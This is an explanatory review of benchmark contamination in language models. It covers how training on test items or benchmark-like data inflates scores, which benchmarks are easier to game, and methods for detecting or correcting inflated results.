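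Gradient similarity detected this kind of specialisation better than embedding-based decontamination did, though imperfectly. High similarity alone also can't separate narrow practice from useful teaching, because a good textbook chapter on fractions should produce gradients that help with GSM8K too. Thankaraj and colleagues emphasise *concentrated* benchmark-adjacent signals, which may be a better guide, since a broad textbook would presumably help with many other tests as well.

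Finally, they audited 46 open-weight models, whose developers publish the model but often not the training data, and found similar patterns. The paper's abstract supports the claim that benchmark-adjacent data can do as much damage as a leaked test, but it gives no figures for any of these results, so it can't be used to estimate how many points such data added to the audited models' scores.

### How exact copies compare

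Exact contamination works differently, at least in small models. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues mixed 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into web text and pretrained a separate model on each mixture at each of five sizes, up to 344 million parameters. The test set has 5,000 competition problems, and the copies included full solutions.

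Up to 10 copies made little difference to the score. It rose sharply at around 100 copies and reached the maximum with the most copies. The same number of copies raised larger models' scores more. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text.

The gain did not carry over to altered problems. When the researchers changed only the wording or only the numbers, the largest model's accuracy was at most 0.04%, however many copies it had trained on. Exact copies of some MuSR mysteries did help with others, but Olmo 3 could already solve some mysteries and had Claude's reasoning to learn from. The models in this study could hardly do competition maths at their size, which left them little to build on except memory.

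Schaeffer and colleagues found a much earlier effect in the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts each successive token of the reference solutions. They fitted a curve to the loss of the uncontaminated models and estimated the level it would approach with unlimited computing power. Including a single copy of the test set in the training data took almost all of their models below that level. Taken literally, this means one copy lowers the loss more than unlimited extra training on clean text would, but the estimate depends on extrapolating the curve a very long way. The same models' scores had barely moved, and predicting a familiar solution is much easier than solving the problem.

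Further training can weaken the effect. When the researchers continued training on fresh web text, lightly contaminated models got better at predicting the MATH solutions, but heavily contaminated ones got worse, apparently because the copies made up a smaller share of what they had trained on. The dividing line between the two groups was 32 copies for the smallest model and 1 copy for a model almost three times as large, so the larger model lost its advantage more easily.

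Finetuning on MATH's official practice problems had a similarly mixed effect. It raised the scores of models that had trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test and lowered the scores of those that had trained on more. The researchers suspect that the more contaminated models learned some maths but also forgot some of the test, which lowered their scores by more than the maths raised them. A drop in a benchmark score after finetuning could therefore sometimes mean that the score has become a more accurate measure of the model's ability.

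The implications for large commercial models are unclear. Meta trained some versions of Llama 4 on 30 trillion tokens, and 100 copies of MATH would be about 0.0005% of that. If the effect depends on the benchmark's share of the training data, a few stray copies in pretraining probably do very little. But large models memorise more readily, and post-training uses far smaller datasets. In the realistic-dose experiment, four exact copies of each mystery and ten epochs of training were enough to bring both Qwen models to at least 99% on the seen items.

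Recitation is also fragile, because a model has to get through the whole solution without straying. If it has a 99% chance of producing each memorised token correctly, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In practice the chance isn't constant, since the next words of a memorised text become easier to predict the further the model has got. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token $t$ roughly follows

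$$L_t \approx E + A\,t^{-\alpha}$$

and the chance of completing a solution of $T$ tokens is $e^{-(L_1 + \dots + L_T)}$. With little contamination, $E$ is well above zero, every token adds risk, and the chance falls exponentially. With heavy contamination, $E$ is close to zero and $\alpha$ can exceed 1. The sum then stays below a fixed limit however long the solution is, so the model can recite even very long solutions.

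Scores also depend on how random the output is, which developers control with a setting called temperature. At 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, and at higher values it picks others more often. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models trained on 10 copies or fewer. The gains in Spiesberger and colleagues' first set of experiments appeared at a temperature of 0.7, which fits the idea that Olmo 3 had learned a method and wasn't repeating memorized answers.

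Full-size models also show signs of exact contamination. In a test reported in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four public base models a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks and let them continue the text. Some of the models wrote out other test items, including the question, options and answer. The paper proposes an "Anti-Hack score", the benchmark score recalculated with every leaked item marked wrong.

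This correction is harsh because a model could have solved some of the leaked items anyway. The model in the earlier example, which can solve 60% of problems and has memorised a random 20% of the test, scores 68%, but its Anti-Hack score is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 48\%$. The true figure, 60%, lies between the two. The correction does nothing for benchmark-adjacent data, since there are no leaked items to mark wrong.

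## Why are some benchmarks easier to game than others?

Training on test items raises some scores far more than others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, finetuned ten open models on the test items of five benchmarks, after checking for signs that the models had already seen them. In a mild version, each model made one pass over three copies of the test mixed with 20,000 ordinary examples. In an intensive version, it made three passes over the test alone. These are the gains in percentage points, averaged over the ten models:

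| Benchmark | Mild | Intensive |
|---|---|---|
| RepliQA (questions about fictional entities) | 26 | 38 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness of answers) | 18 | 30 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 12 | 18 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 9 |
| ARC-Challenge (grade-school science) | 5 | 11 |

These gains depend heavily on how much a model had left to gain, so they shouldn't be read as a ranking of how easy the benchmarks are to game. In the earlier formula for a partly memorised test, memorisation adds $m(1-p)$ to the score. With half the test memorised, a model that could already solve 90% gains 5 points, and one that could solve 10% gains 45. RepliQA leaves a lot of room for gains because its questions are about fictional entities, where general knowledge doesn't help. The largest Yi model gained 92.9 points on it, so it must have started at 7.1% or lower. Gains also differ a lot between models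 on the same benchmark, and the intensive gains on GSM8K run from 3 to 55 points.

The experiment also assumes that the test is in the training data. How likely that is depends on the test items, and so does how much a model can gain from material that only resembles the test.

### A narrow range of items

Suppose that a benchmark's items follow $K$ equally common solution patterns, and that a developer trains on $N$ random examples of the same kind. The expected share of patterns that turn up at least once in training is

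$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^N$$

If all patterns were equally common, 5,000 examples would cover about 99% of them in a benchmark with a thousand patterns and 0.5% in one with a million. Real patterns aren't equally common, and the rare ones take more examples to cover, but the difference between a narrow benchmark and a broad one is still very large. GSM8K must be near the narrow end, since its problems take only a few steps of basic arithmetic.

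A benchmark is easier to game when one method works on all its questions, even if they look varied. MuSR's murder mysteries have different characters, settings and weapons, but a model that learns to check each suspect's means, motive and opportunity can use that method on all of them. That is probably why training on some mysteries raised scores on others by about 20 points.

Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles gave no clear gain, even though the benchmark looks just as easy to game, since a program generates its puzzles in a single format. One possible reason is that applying the method to a logic grid is harder than learning it. A large grid needs a long chain of eliminations, and one mistake spoils the answer. The contrast is weak evidence, because Spiesberger and colleagues offer another explanation and Olmo 3 had already trained on many of the puzzles. Still, it suggests that a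 uniform format isn't enough to make a benchmark easy to game. The items also have to share something that a model can learn from examples and doesn't already know.

### How cheaply someone can make more items

MBPP is easy to imitate because a model can reword the tasks and the existing tests can filter out wrong solutions. MuSR took more work. Spiesberger and colleagues could regenerate its murder mysteries because the underlying fact trees were public, but they had to leave out another category, object placement, because the published data wasn't enough to recreate its stories in the same style.

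Sun and colleagues note that the 448 questions of GPQA cost over $120,000 to write, or about $270 each. That makes new questions of the same quality expensive to produce, but it doesn't prevent rewording of the old ones, as the Soofi S case showed.

A selection effect influences most of the evidence on soft contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues chose their benchmarks partly because they could generate new items and duplicates for them. The 20-point gain on MuSR therefore comes from a benchmark that is unusually easy to imitate, and the same effort might raise scores much less on one written by specialists.

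### Automatic checking cuts both ways

If a program can check the answers to a benchmark's problems, a developer can have a model write a hundred thousand similar problems with solutions and discard the ones that fail. Computing power is then the main limit on how many the developer can make. Without such a program, a person would have to review the training data to keep wrong answers from accumulating.

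The same check makes reinforcement learning possible. If a model trained this way gets better at problems it has never seen, that improvement is real, at least for problems of that kind.

Some figures for AIME, an American school maths contest with whole-number answers, illustrate how strong ordinary practice can be. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three ways of finetuning the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

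| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 29.2 | 21.7 |
| 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks, including both AIME tests | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 62.5 | 60.0 |

A large supply of worked examples raised the score at least about twice as much as training on the test did. The training imitated written solutions rather than using reinforcement learning, but both methods need the same kind of supply. A reader can't tell from the 60% score alone whether the model has become good at mathematics or good at contest problems with whole-number answers. One would expect fast progress in a checkable field in either case.

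In the blog post *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the benchmark builder shash42 argues that tasks that are easy to collect and quick to verify often cover only a small part of the skill a benchmark is named for. shash42 suggests imagining a model trained on enough similar samples to score 90%, then asking what it still couldn't do. For MBPP, there would be a lot it couldn't do. For example, the model might well be unable to find a bug in a program spread over fifty files, or to notice that a customer has asked for the wrong thing.

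A checker can also reward conventions unrelated to the skill being tested. *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026) describes an office task whose checker accepts a phone number in only one format, which the instructions don't specify. Two Anthropic models each score 20% on it, although Heiner says the stronger one does the task correctly 80% of the time and loses marks for formatting. Training on a few similar tasks would teach that model the format and could raise its score from 20% to 80% without making it more capable.

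Multiple-choice questions, the easiest kind to check, have a similar weakness because their wrong options are often artificial, which can make the right one stand out. shash42 reports that models can answer at least half of MMMU Pro, a test of image understanding, without seeing the images. GPQA used a trained model to find and remove questions with such shortcuts.

### Easy items

Easier CodeForces problems, by the site's difficulty rating, were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data. Similarly, in the ZebraLogic search, most of the closest matches other than verbatim copies were simple logic grids of the sort found in puzzle books, far easier than the test items. This makes sense because many more people write about easy problems than hard ones. An easy problem is also more likely to need only one idea, which a single training text can supply. However, part of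 the CodeForces pattern could come from the AI judge, if it detects shared algorithms more readily in simple problems.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build difficulty into a formal model of how benchmarks lose their value. They write the power of an item to distinguish between leading models as

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)\,(1 - z)$$

where $\theta$ is the item's difficulty, $c$ is the capability of the best models, and $z$, between 0 and 1, is how far the item has become predictable through leaks or targeted training. The function $\phi$ peaks when difficulty matches capability. An item of exactly the right difficulty with $z = 0.8$ keeps only a fifth of its power. Easy items lose theirs even without any leak, because $c$ grows past them.

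Esposito and Zhang add that hard items are less likely to leak, since specialists write them in controlled settings. They don't measure this, and there are counterexamples. GPQA's questions are hard, yet all of them ended up in Soofi S's training data. The verbatim ZebraLogic copies were more common among the larger, harder puzzles. Difficulty seems to protect against chance duplicates, but not against someone copying the whole file.

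Hard items also leave more room for inflation when they do leak, by the $m(1-p)$ argument above. Some items only look hard because the model used to select them failed them by chance. Suppose a builder tests a model that solves 70% of the candidate questions and keeps only the 30% it fails. That model scores 0% on the finished benchmark, but as shash42 points out, a new model of the same ability would score 70% if the failures had been pure chance. Failures are never entirely random, but even partly random ones make scores rise faster than ability.

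### How many skills one item needs

Narrow practice should raise scores less on items that combine many skills. If an item needs $k$ skills and a model applies each one correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others, it solves the item with probability $q^k$. With $q = 0.6$, training that raises a single skill to 0.9 lifts the score from 60% to 90% on items that need only that skill, but from 13% to 19% on items that need it and three others.

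The exception is when one weak skill holds the score down. If a model has three of the four skills at 0.95 and the last at 0.3, raising the last one to 0.9 takes the score from 26% to 77%. MuSR may be an example, since Olmo 3 could presumably read a story and draw simple conclusions well enough, and lacked only the procedure. There is little direct evidence on this property, because nobody seems to have varied the number of skills while holding everything else fixed.

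### Choosing web pages that resemble a benchmark

Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, tested what happens when a developer deliberately aims pretraining at benchmarks without writing any new text. Their method selects documents from an existing web corpus:

1. Embed the practice questions of ten standard benchmarks, such as MMLU and ARC, together with a sample of 10 million documents.
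2. Let each benchmark question rank the documents by similarity, and score each document by the best rank it gets from any question.
3. Train a small classifier to recognise the top tenth, run it over the whole corpus, and keep the best 10% of the text.

In a comparison that involved training over 500 models, those trained on the targeted data needed only 35–55% as much computing power as those trained with the best existing filters to reach the same average score on the ten benchmarks. Models trained on unfiltered data needed 4.7 times as much computing power as those trained on the targeted data.

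They then tested models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, on 39 other benchmarks as well:

| Documents selected for | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| general quality (an existing filter) | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| similarity to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| similarity to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Targeting the ten standard benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points but lowered scores on the other 39 by 2.1 points. Anyone who judged the models by the ten alone would have picked the one that was worse on the other 39. Targeting the 39 produced scores on them barely higher than the existing filter did, which fits the idea that a broad collection of tasks is harder to target than a narrow one.

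It's debatable whether to call this gaming. Even the top-ranked documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest benchmark question, so the model trained mostly on ordinary web pages about relevant subjects, and what it learned from them was presumably real. However, its scores on the ten benchmarks became less predictive of its performance on everything else. Synthetic data can resemble a benchmark much more closely, so the trade-off could be larger, but the study didn't test that. It also covered only English text and didn't check whether the differences persist after post-training.

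Filtering helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. It cut the computing power needed by a factor of 10.4 for ARC-Easy (simple science questions), 9.5 for PIQA (everyday physical tasks), 5.2 for MMLU and 1.8 for WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous word refers to). Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that filtering works best when the relevant information is in particular documents, as facts about science are, and worst when it is spread across language in general. WebQuestions doesn't fit this explanation very well, because it also asks for facts but the factor was only 2.8.

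### Public items and secret ones

Once a test and its answers are online, keeping them out of training data takes active effort. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of real problems from public Python projects, which a model must fix so that the project's tests pass. Heiner, presenting work by Surge, says that Claude Opus can write out the rest of a task word for word when given the start, and can reproduce answers too. Surge sells evaluation data, so an independent check would be useful.

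Most developers train on much the same web data, which suggests that models' exposure to test questions through that data depends largely on the benchmark. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) supports this with results for 47 public models on four older benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU. Using paraphrased items to control for contamination left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.997 between the two versions. Only 3 of 188 model-benchmark combinations showed confirmed evidence that one model had benefited more than others. The method would tend to miss soft contamination, though, because a model trained on reworded test questions should also do well on the paraphrases.

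Keeping a test secret stops memorisation, but it doesn't stop developers from training on the same kind of problem. If no item has leaked, $m$ is zero and the score is $p$, the share of such problems that the model can solve. A developer can raise $p$ without access to the test, because the benchmark's builder has to tell people what it measures and usually publishes sample items, which is enough to start generating similar ones.

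Mizrahi and colleagues have the cleanest evidence that keeping test questions secret may not make a benchmark much harder to game. In a smaller experiment, they selected documents by similarity to either the benchmarks' practice questions or the test questions themselves. The average scores were 62.3 and 62.4, respectively. In the MuSR experiments, scores rose as much on the unseen mysteries, which were in effect a secret test, as on the seen ones. Secrecy may not slow saturation much either, according to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), although only 4 of its 60 benchmarks were private.

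Each use of a secret test also reveals a little about it. Heiner cites a finding that, before releasing Llama 4, Meta tried 27 private model variants on LM Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. The same approach would work on a secret test. Suppose a developer submits 27 variants to a 100-item test, and each variant can solve 50% of such problems. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, so if the errors are independent, the highest of the 27 scores will be around 60% on average.

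### What regular replacement adds

Questions written after a model's training ended can't be in its training data, even if they are public. Regularly replacing a benchmark's questions also stops duplicates from building up over the years and makes it pointless to tune model variants to one set of questions. Benchmark builders can also publish the retired questions so that outsiders can look for errors.

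Rewriting old items takes much less work than writing new ones, but it doesn't work reliably. Sun and colleagues tested 20 methods, including paraphrase, translation, extra answer options and new questions based on the old ones. They checked whether a model that hadn't trained on the test got the same questions right as before (fidelity), and whether the rewrite removed the advantage of training on the original (resistance). No method was significantly more resistant than leaving the test alone across all five benchmarks, and none did well on both measures. Changes heavy enough to make a memorised answer useless also turn the item into a different question.

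Writing truly new test items is expensive. Heiner estimates that a hypothetical serious coding benchmark would cost $15 million for 1,000 tasks, each taking an engineer 60 hours, plus $5 million a year to replace a third of them. Esposito and Zhang expect the cost to rise faster and faster as models improve, because fewer people will be able to write questions hard enough to test them. They recommend protected pools of live items, with public rules for how the pools work. Changing a test also makes scores from different years harder to compare. For this reason, *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of coding systems, recommends fixed benchmarks for comparing methods and changing ones for judging the latest models.

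Replacing a benchmark's items with new ones of the same kind doesn't remove the advantage of practice. AIME sets new problems every year, but if a model has trained on a million contest problems, that training also helps on next year's problems. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that draw fresh items from a growing pool. This would prevent duplicates, but their own MuSR result suggests that it wouldn't prevent shallow generalization. To do that, benchmark builders have to change what the items require a model to do.

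### Eight benchmarks compared

No study seems to rank well-known benchmarks by measured susceptibility to gaming. The closest is an experiment by Sun and colleagues, which measures the effect of training on exact test items. Of the eight benchmarks below, it covers only GSM8K.

The ratings in this table therefore come from analysis of the properties discussed above and of how each benchmark works. "High" always means more exposed. The ratings shouldn't be added up, because nobody knows how much weight each property deserves. Three of the benchmarks appear here for the first time. ARC-AGI-2 has puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. FrontierMath has very difficult problems written by mathematicians, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many academic fields.

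| Benchmark | Narrow range | Cheap to imitate | Automatic checking | Public items | Few skills per item | Easy items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | High: short word problems with few patterns | High: templates are enough | High: one number | High: test and answers online | High: reading and arithmetic | High: grade-school level |
| AIME | Medium: recurring contest topics | Medium: many past problems to vary, but good new ones take skill | High: one whole number | Medium: new each year, public afterwards | Medium: often combines techniques | Medium: hard for students, but well below research level |
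| GPQA Diamond | Medium: a few sciences | Medium: easy to reword, costly to write anew | High: multiple choice | High: published in full | Medium: specialist knowledge plus reasoning | Low: graduate level |
| MBPP | High: short, standard functions | High: models can write tasks and tests | High: test cases | High: tasks and solutions online | High: one small function | High: entry-level |
| SWE-bench Verified | Medium: varied faults, but few projects and one language | Medium: many public fixes, but each needs a working test setup | High: the project's tests | High: problems and fixes are on GitHub | Low: finding, understanding and changing code | Medium: routine work for a professional |
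| ARC-AGI-2 | Medium: one format, many rules | Medium: grids are cheap, new kinds of rule are not | High: exact match of the grid | Low: practice puzzles public, main test sets withheld | Medium: often several rules at once | Medium: people can solve them, but the rules are unfamiliar |
| FrontierMath | Low: many branches of mathematics | Low: needs expert authors | High: a program checks the answer | Low: most problems unpublished | Low: deep knowledge and long derivations | Low: hard even for specialists |
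| Humanity's Last Exam | Low: many academic fields | Low: needs experts in each field | High: short answers or multiple choice | High: main set published, some questions held back | Medium: often one piece of rare knowledge plus reasoning | Low: expert level |

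## How can inflated scores be told from real gains?

A high score on an easily gamed benchmark isn't necessarily inflated. The surest check would be to retrain the model without the suspicious data. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model, so they use indirect methods, each of which misses some kind of inflation.

### Before and after the training cutoff

If a benchmark's items are dated, anyone can compare a model's accuracy on items written before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The model can't have memorised items that didn't exist yet, so a drop in accuracy after the cutoff suggests that earlier items, or close variants of them, were in the training data. Researchers have found clear drops of this kind on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems.

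The comparison misses anything that helps equally on both sides of the cutoff, such as practice on data similar to the benchmark. A flat result also doesn't rule out that the model trained on the source material. In *Test of Time* (2026), first circulated in 2025 as *Beyond Memorization*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues started from 20,277 maths and physics papers posted on arXiv over 26 months. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from these papers into multi-step questions with one definite answer, and 1,643 questions remained after checks. Eight models from four families showed no drop at their cutoffs. On average, they scored 2.2 points higher on questions from later papers, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 3.8.

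One explanation is that rewriting a theorem as a question changes it so much that having trained on the original no longer helps a model answer. To test this, the researchers blanked out terms in abstracts and had models fill them in. On papers from an earlier benchmark, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower when the papers were published after their training cutoffs. On 400 of the study's own papers, the drop for three other models was only 0.7 to 2.3 points. This is weak evidence, because with five blanks per paper a difference of two points is roughly one standard error. But rewriting LiveCodeBench problems while keeping their solutions also removed the drop after the cutoff on that benchmark. This fits the earlier finding that small models trained on exact copies of MATH problems failed when the wording or numbers changed.

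Scores may also have failed to drop because the later questions were easier. All eight models did better on the later physics questions, by up to 5.9 points, which memorisation can't explain. Multi-step problems may also depend so much on skill that having read the paper hardly helps. Model-written questions may still help benchmark builders reduce the effect of verbatim memory, but auditors can't treat the missing drop as proof of clean training data.

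A test for contamination can also flag a model that isn't contaminated. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models on forecasting questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, and four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, which an auditor would normally read as contamination. They attribute the difference to recency: models know more about the period around their cutoff, and that knowledge becomes outdated.

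They also prove that scores alone can't separate the two effects. Let $g$ be the time from the cutoff to the date of a question, negative for earlier questions. Write $m(g)$ for the model's observed error, $m_0(g)$ for the error it would make without leaked information, and $L(g)$ for the reduction due to leaks. Then

$$m(g) = m_0(g) - L(g), \qquad L(g) = 0 \text{ for } g \ge 0$$

Suppose the measured error $m$ is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. The earlier figure could reflect an error without leakage, $m_0$, of 0.15 and no leak, or an $m_0$ of 0.25 and a leak $L$ that lowers it by 0.10. More questions would measure $m$ more precisely but wouldn't separate $m_0$ from $L$.

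Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to separate memorisation from recency. The first is to look for a jump exactly at the training cutoff, since the effect of recency should fade smoothly while memorisation stops at that date. This requires many questions from around a well-documented cutoff, and it only measures the leak close to that date. The second is to subtract the change in a control model whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. If the audited model's error rises by 0.05 from the earlier to the later questions and the control's rises by 0.03, the estimated inflation is 0.02. The control must respond to recency in the same way as the audited model. If it is too weak to do so, the inflation will look larger than it is.

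Both methods detected leaks that the researchers had planted in test models, and neither flagged a clean model. Among leading commercial models, the researchers found one case with clear signs of a leak at the cutoff. They found no significant leak at the tested cutoffs in five models that had failed the simple comparison, although the methods could have missed small leaks.

Recency presumably matters less in mathematics, where knowing recent events doesn't help solve a new problem. But problems can become harder or easier over time, which causes the same confusion. The jump method also can't be used on a contest like AIME, because its 2024 and 2025 benchmarks have too few questions, only 30 each.

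### Scores on a reference benchmark

A statistical test called ConStat compares a model's score on the original benchmark with its score on a reference benchmark. The reference can be a reworded copy of the original, a new set of comparable questions or a different benchmark of the same skill. The auditor runs a range of other models on both benchmarks and fits a curve that predicts the original score from the reference score. If models that get 50% on the reference typically get 60% on the original, a model that gets 50% on the reference and 72% on the original is 12 points above the prediction. The auditor then resamples the data to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

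Unlike the Inflation Score, this test doesn't require a version of the model trained without the extra data. But what it can detect depends on the choice of reference. For example, a reference made of fresh MuSR mysteries would fail to detect inflation in a model trained on duplicates of other mysteries. A different set of detective puzzles might detect it, but might also flag a model whose developers had simply taught it more about the original benchmark's topics.

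Even with a good reference, the test can only find models that are inflated relative to their peers. If every model has gained ten points from training on GSM8K-style problems, the curve already includes those points and no model stands out. The significance level sets the rate of false alarms, so an auditor who tests 50 clean models at the 5% level should expect two or three to fail.

### Showing the model another item first

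CoDeC, which Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues present in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2026), doesn't ask the model to answer anything. The auditor measures how probable the model finds the text of a benchmark item $x$, first alone and then after another item $x'$ from the same benchmark. With log-probabilities averaged over the tokens of $x$, the change is

$$\Delta(x) = \log p(x \mid x') - \log p(x)$$

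The contamination score is the share of items for which $\Delta(x)$ is negative. If a model hasn't trained on GSM8K, putting the problem about the farmer's pears before the one about the baker's rolls should make the second problem easier to predict, because the model picks up the style from the first. A model that has trained on GSM8K has already learned the style, and the extra problem can disrupt its recall of the memorized text.

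The researchers tested CoDeC on models with known training data and measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a dataset from the training data gets a higher score than one the model hasn't seen. CoDeC reached 99.9%, compared with 76%, 79% and 90% for three older methods. A yes-or-no verdict on a dataset would also need a threshold, and AUC doesn't measure how often such verdicts would be wrong. Typical scores for unseen datasets ranged from 0 to 60%, and the researchers warn that a score near 50% means little for a very diverse dataset.

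Many of the training datasets in this comparison were sections of huge text collections, so the 99.9% doesn't show how well CoDeC would detect a few stray copies of a small test. The finetuning experiments are more relevant here. Finetuning a model on a dataset consistently raised its CoDeC score for that dataset above 90%. Finetuning on MMLU also gave high scores for MMLU questions left out of the training data, and training on altered versions gave high scores for the originals.

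CoDeC can therefore detect some benchmark-adjacent data, which filters for matching text miss. But a high score doesn't prove that the test was in the training data, as Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge, because closely related synthetic data also raises the score. The score also doesn't measure how many benchmark points the model gained. Other researchers have started using the method anyway. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, uses it to audit all its datasets before comparing ways of prompting a model to reason. CoDeC requires the probability of each token in a given text, which outsiders can't always get for commercial models.

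*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) describes a more speculative audit. Song, Yan and colleagues have several copies of a model each delete part of a question, reword it and add noise, then ask another copy to answer from the combined versions. Damaged questions shouldn't be easier than intact ones, so they interpret higher scores as a sign that fragments have triggered the model's memory of the test. They found such gains in multiple models. However, the audit used only 100 multiple-choice questions, so small gains could be due to chance. Seeing a question restated several times might also raise scores without memorization, for example by clarifying what the question asks.

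### Giving every model the same practice

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the effect of practice by comparing a model that has seen 3 problems in the style of GSM8K with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may need real reasoning to solve another such problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern. If it is unknown how much practice each model has had, one option is to give all of them a lot of practice.

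This is the approach that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested on 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from late 2023 onwards began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. Moving the date by a few months made no important difference. They then fitted a regression to the models' scores on MMLU and GSM8K:

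$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c) + \theta D + r$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, $c$ is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and $r$ is the score from guessing. The variable $D$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others. The coefficient $\theta$ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

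The researchers then finetuned every model on the same data and repeated the regression. They used about 100,000 practice questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems from two collections, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, for GSM8K. The table shows $\theta$ in percentage points, including results for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The researchers normally score these two by checking which answer text the model assigns the highest probability, without listing the options in the question.

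| Benchmark and format | Before equal finetuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, options not listed | 0.1 | – |
| ARC-Challenge, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, options not listed | 1.2 | – |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models' advantage on MMLU and GSM8K practically disappeared, mainly because the older models gained far more from the finetuning. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the advantage appeared only when the researchers listed the answer options. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorised questions are an unlikely explanation. Newer models were apparently better at answering multiple-choice questions. Consistent with this, their lead on MMLU shrank to 0.8 points when the researchers stopped listing the options.

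The researchers also recreated the gap on purpose. Using only older models, they finetuned a copy of each and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Finetuning both groups again reduced the lead to 0.6 points on each benchmark, so the adjustment removes nearly all of an advantage known to come from practice.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the best scores at each level of computation before and after the newer models arrived. On their measure, the improvement was about six times smaller once all models had received the same finetuning. Practice also partly explained why scores jumped suddenly with scale. Older models normally needed around $10^{22}$ operations of pretraining to rise above chance on MMLU, but only about $6 \times 10^{20}$ after training on 64,000 practice questions.

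The experiment shows that a modest amount of extra training could supply the newer models' advantage, but not that five sixths of AI progress in this period was fake. The comparison holds training computation fixed, so it leaves out any gains from increasing it. More importantly, finetuning on 600,000 maths problems may teach a model some maths. If newer models had learned the same maths during pretraining, their lead would have been real but would still vanish after equal finetuning. The multiple-choice results are stronger evidence of inflation, because MMLU isn't supposed to measure skill at handling four listed options.

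### Agreement between rankings

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt applied the same idea to 24 benchmarks and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They finetuned each model on each benchmark's own practice set before testing it, producing 1,464 finetuned models.

They then checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. Their measure, Kendall's $\tau$, is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average $\tau$ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. The measure increased for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Between the two maths benchmarks, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

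Rankings could agree and still be wrong, for instance if finetuning imposed its own order. The researchers have good evidence against this. They ranked the base models, before any finetuning, by how well each predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent to be in the training data. That ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after finetuning, with an average $\tau$ of 0.78, so the order seems to reflect differences that already existed. It's less clear that all the disagreement finetuning removed was noise. Some models may really have been better at medicine and others at common sense until finetuning evened them out.

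Equal preparation is also difficult in practice because many benchmarks don't come with a practice set, and the choice of substitute can change scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that the same small model's score on MATH500, a selection of MATH problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on which collection its 1,000 finetuning examples came from.

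Their alternative uses reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself, with a single labelled example. The model first trains on that example to learn the format. It then attempts each of the other questions repeatedly, and the training rewards its most frequent answer, whether or not it is right. Scores were nearly the same on questions included in this process and questions left out, so the model wasn't just adapting to particular questions.

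Wang and Heckel applied this procedure to a maths model from the Qwen family and to versions that other researchers had finetuned for reasoning. In the original reports, the finetuned versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After the models received the same extra training, the gap almost disappeared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's solutions, was an exception and kept a consistent lead. This is evidence that synthetic data can produce gains that remain after the same extra training. However, as with the finetuning of older models, the procedure may improve the base model's maths as well as its familiarity with the task.

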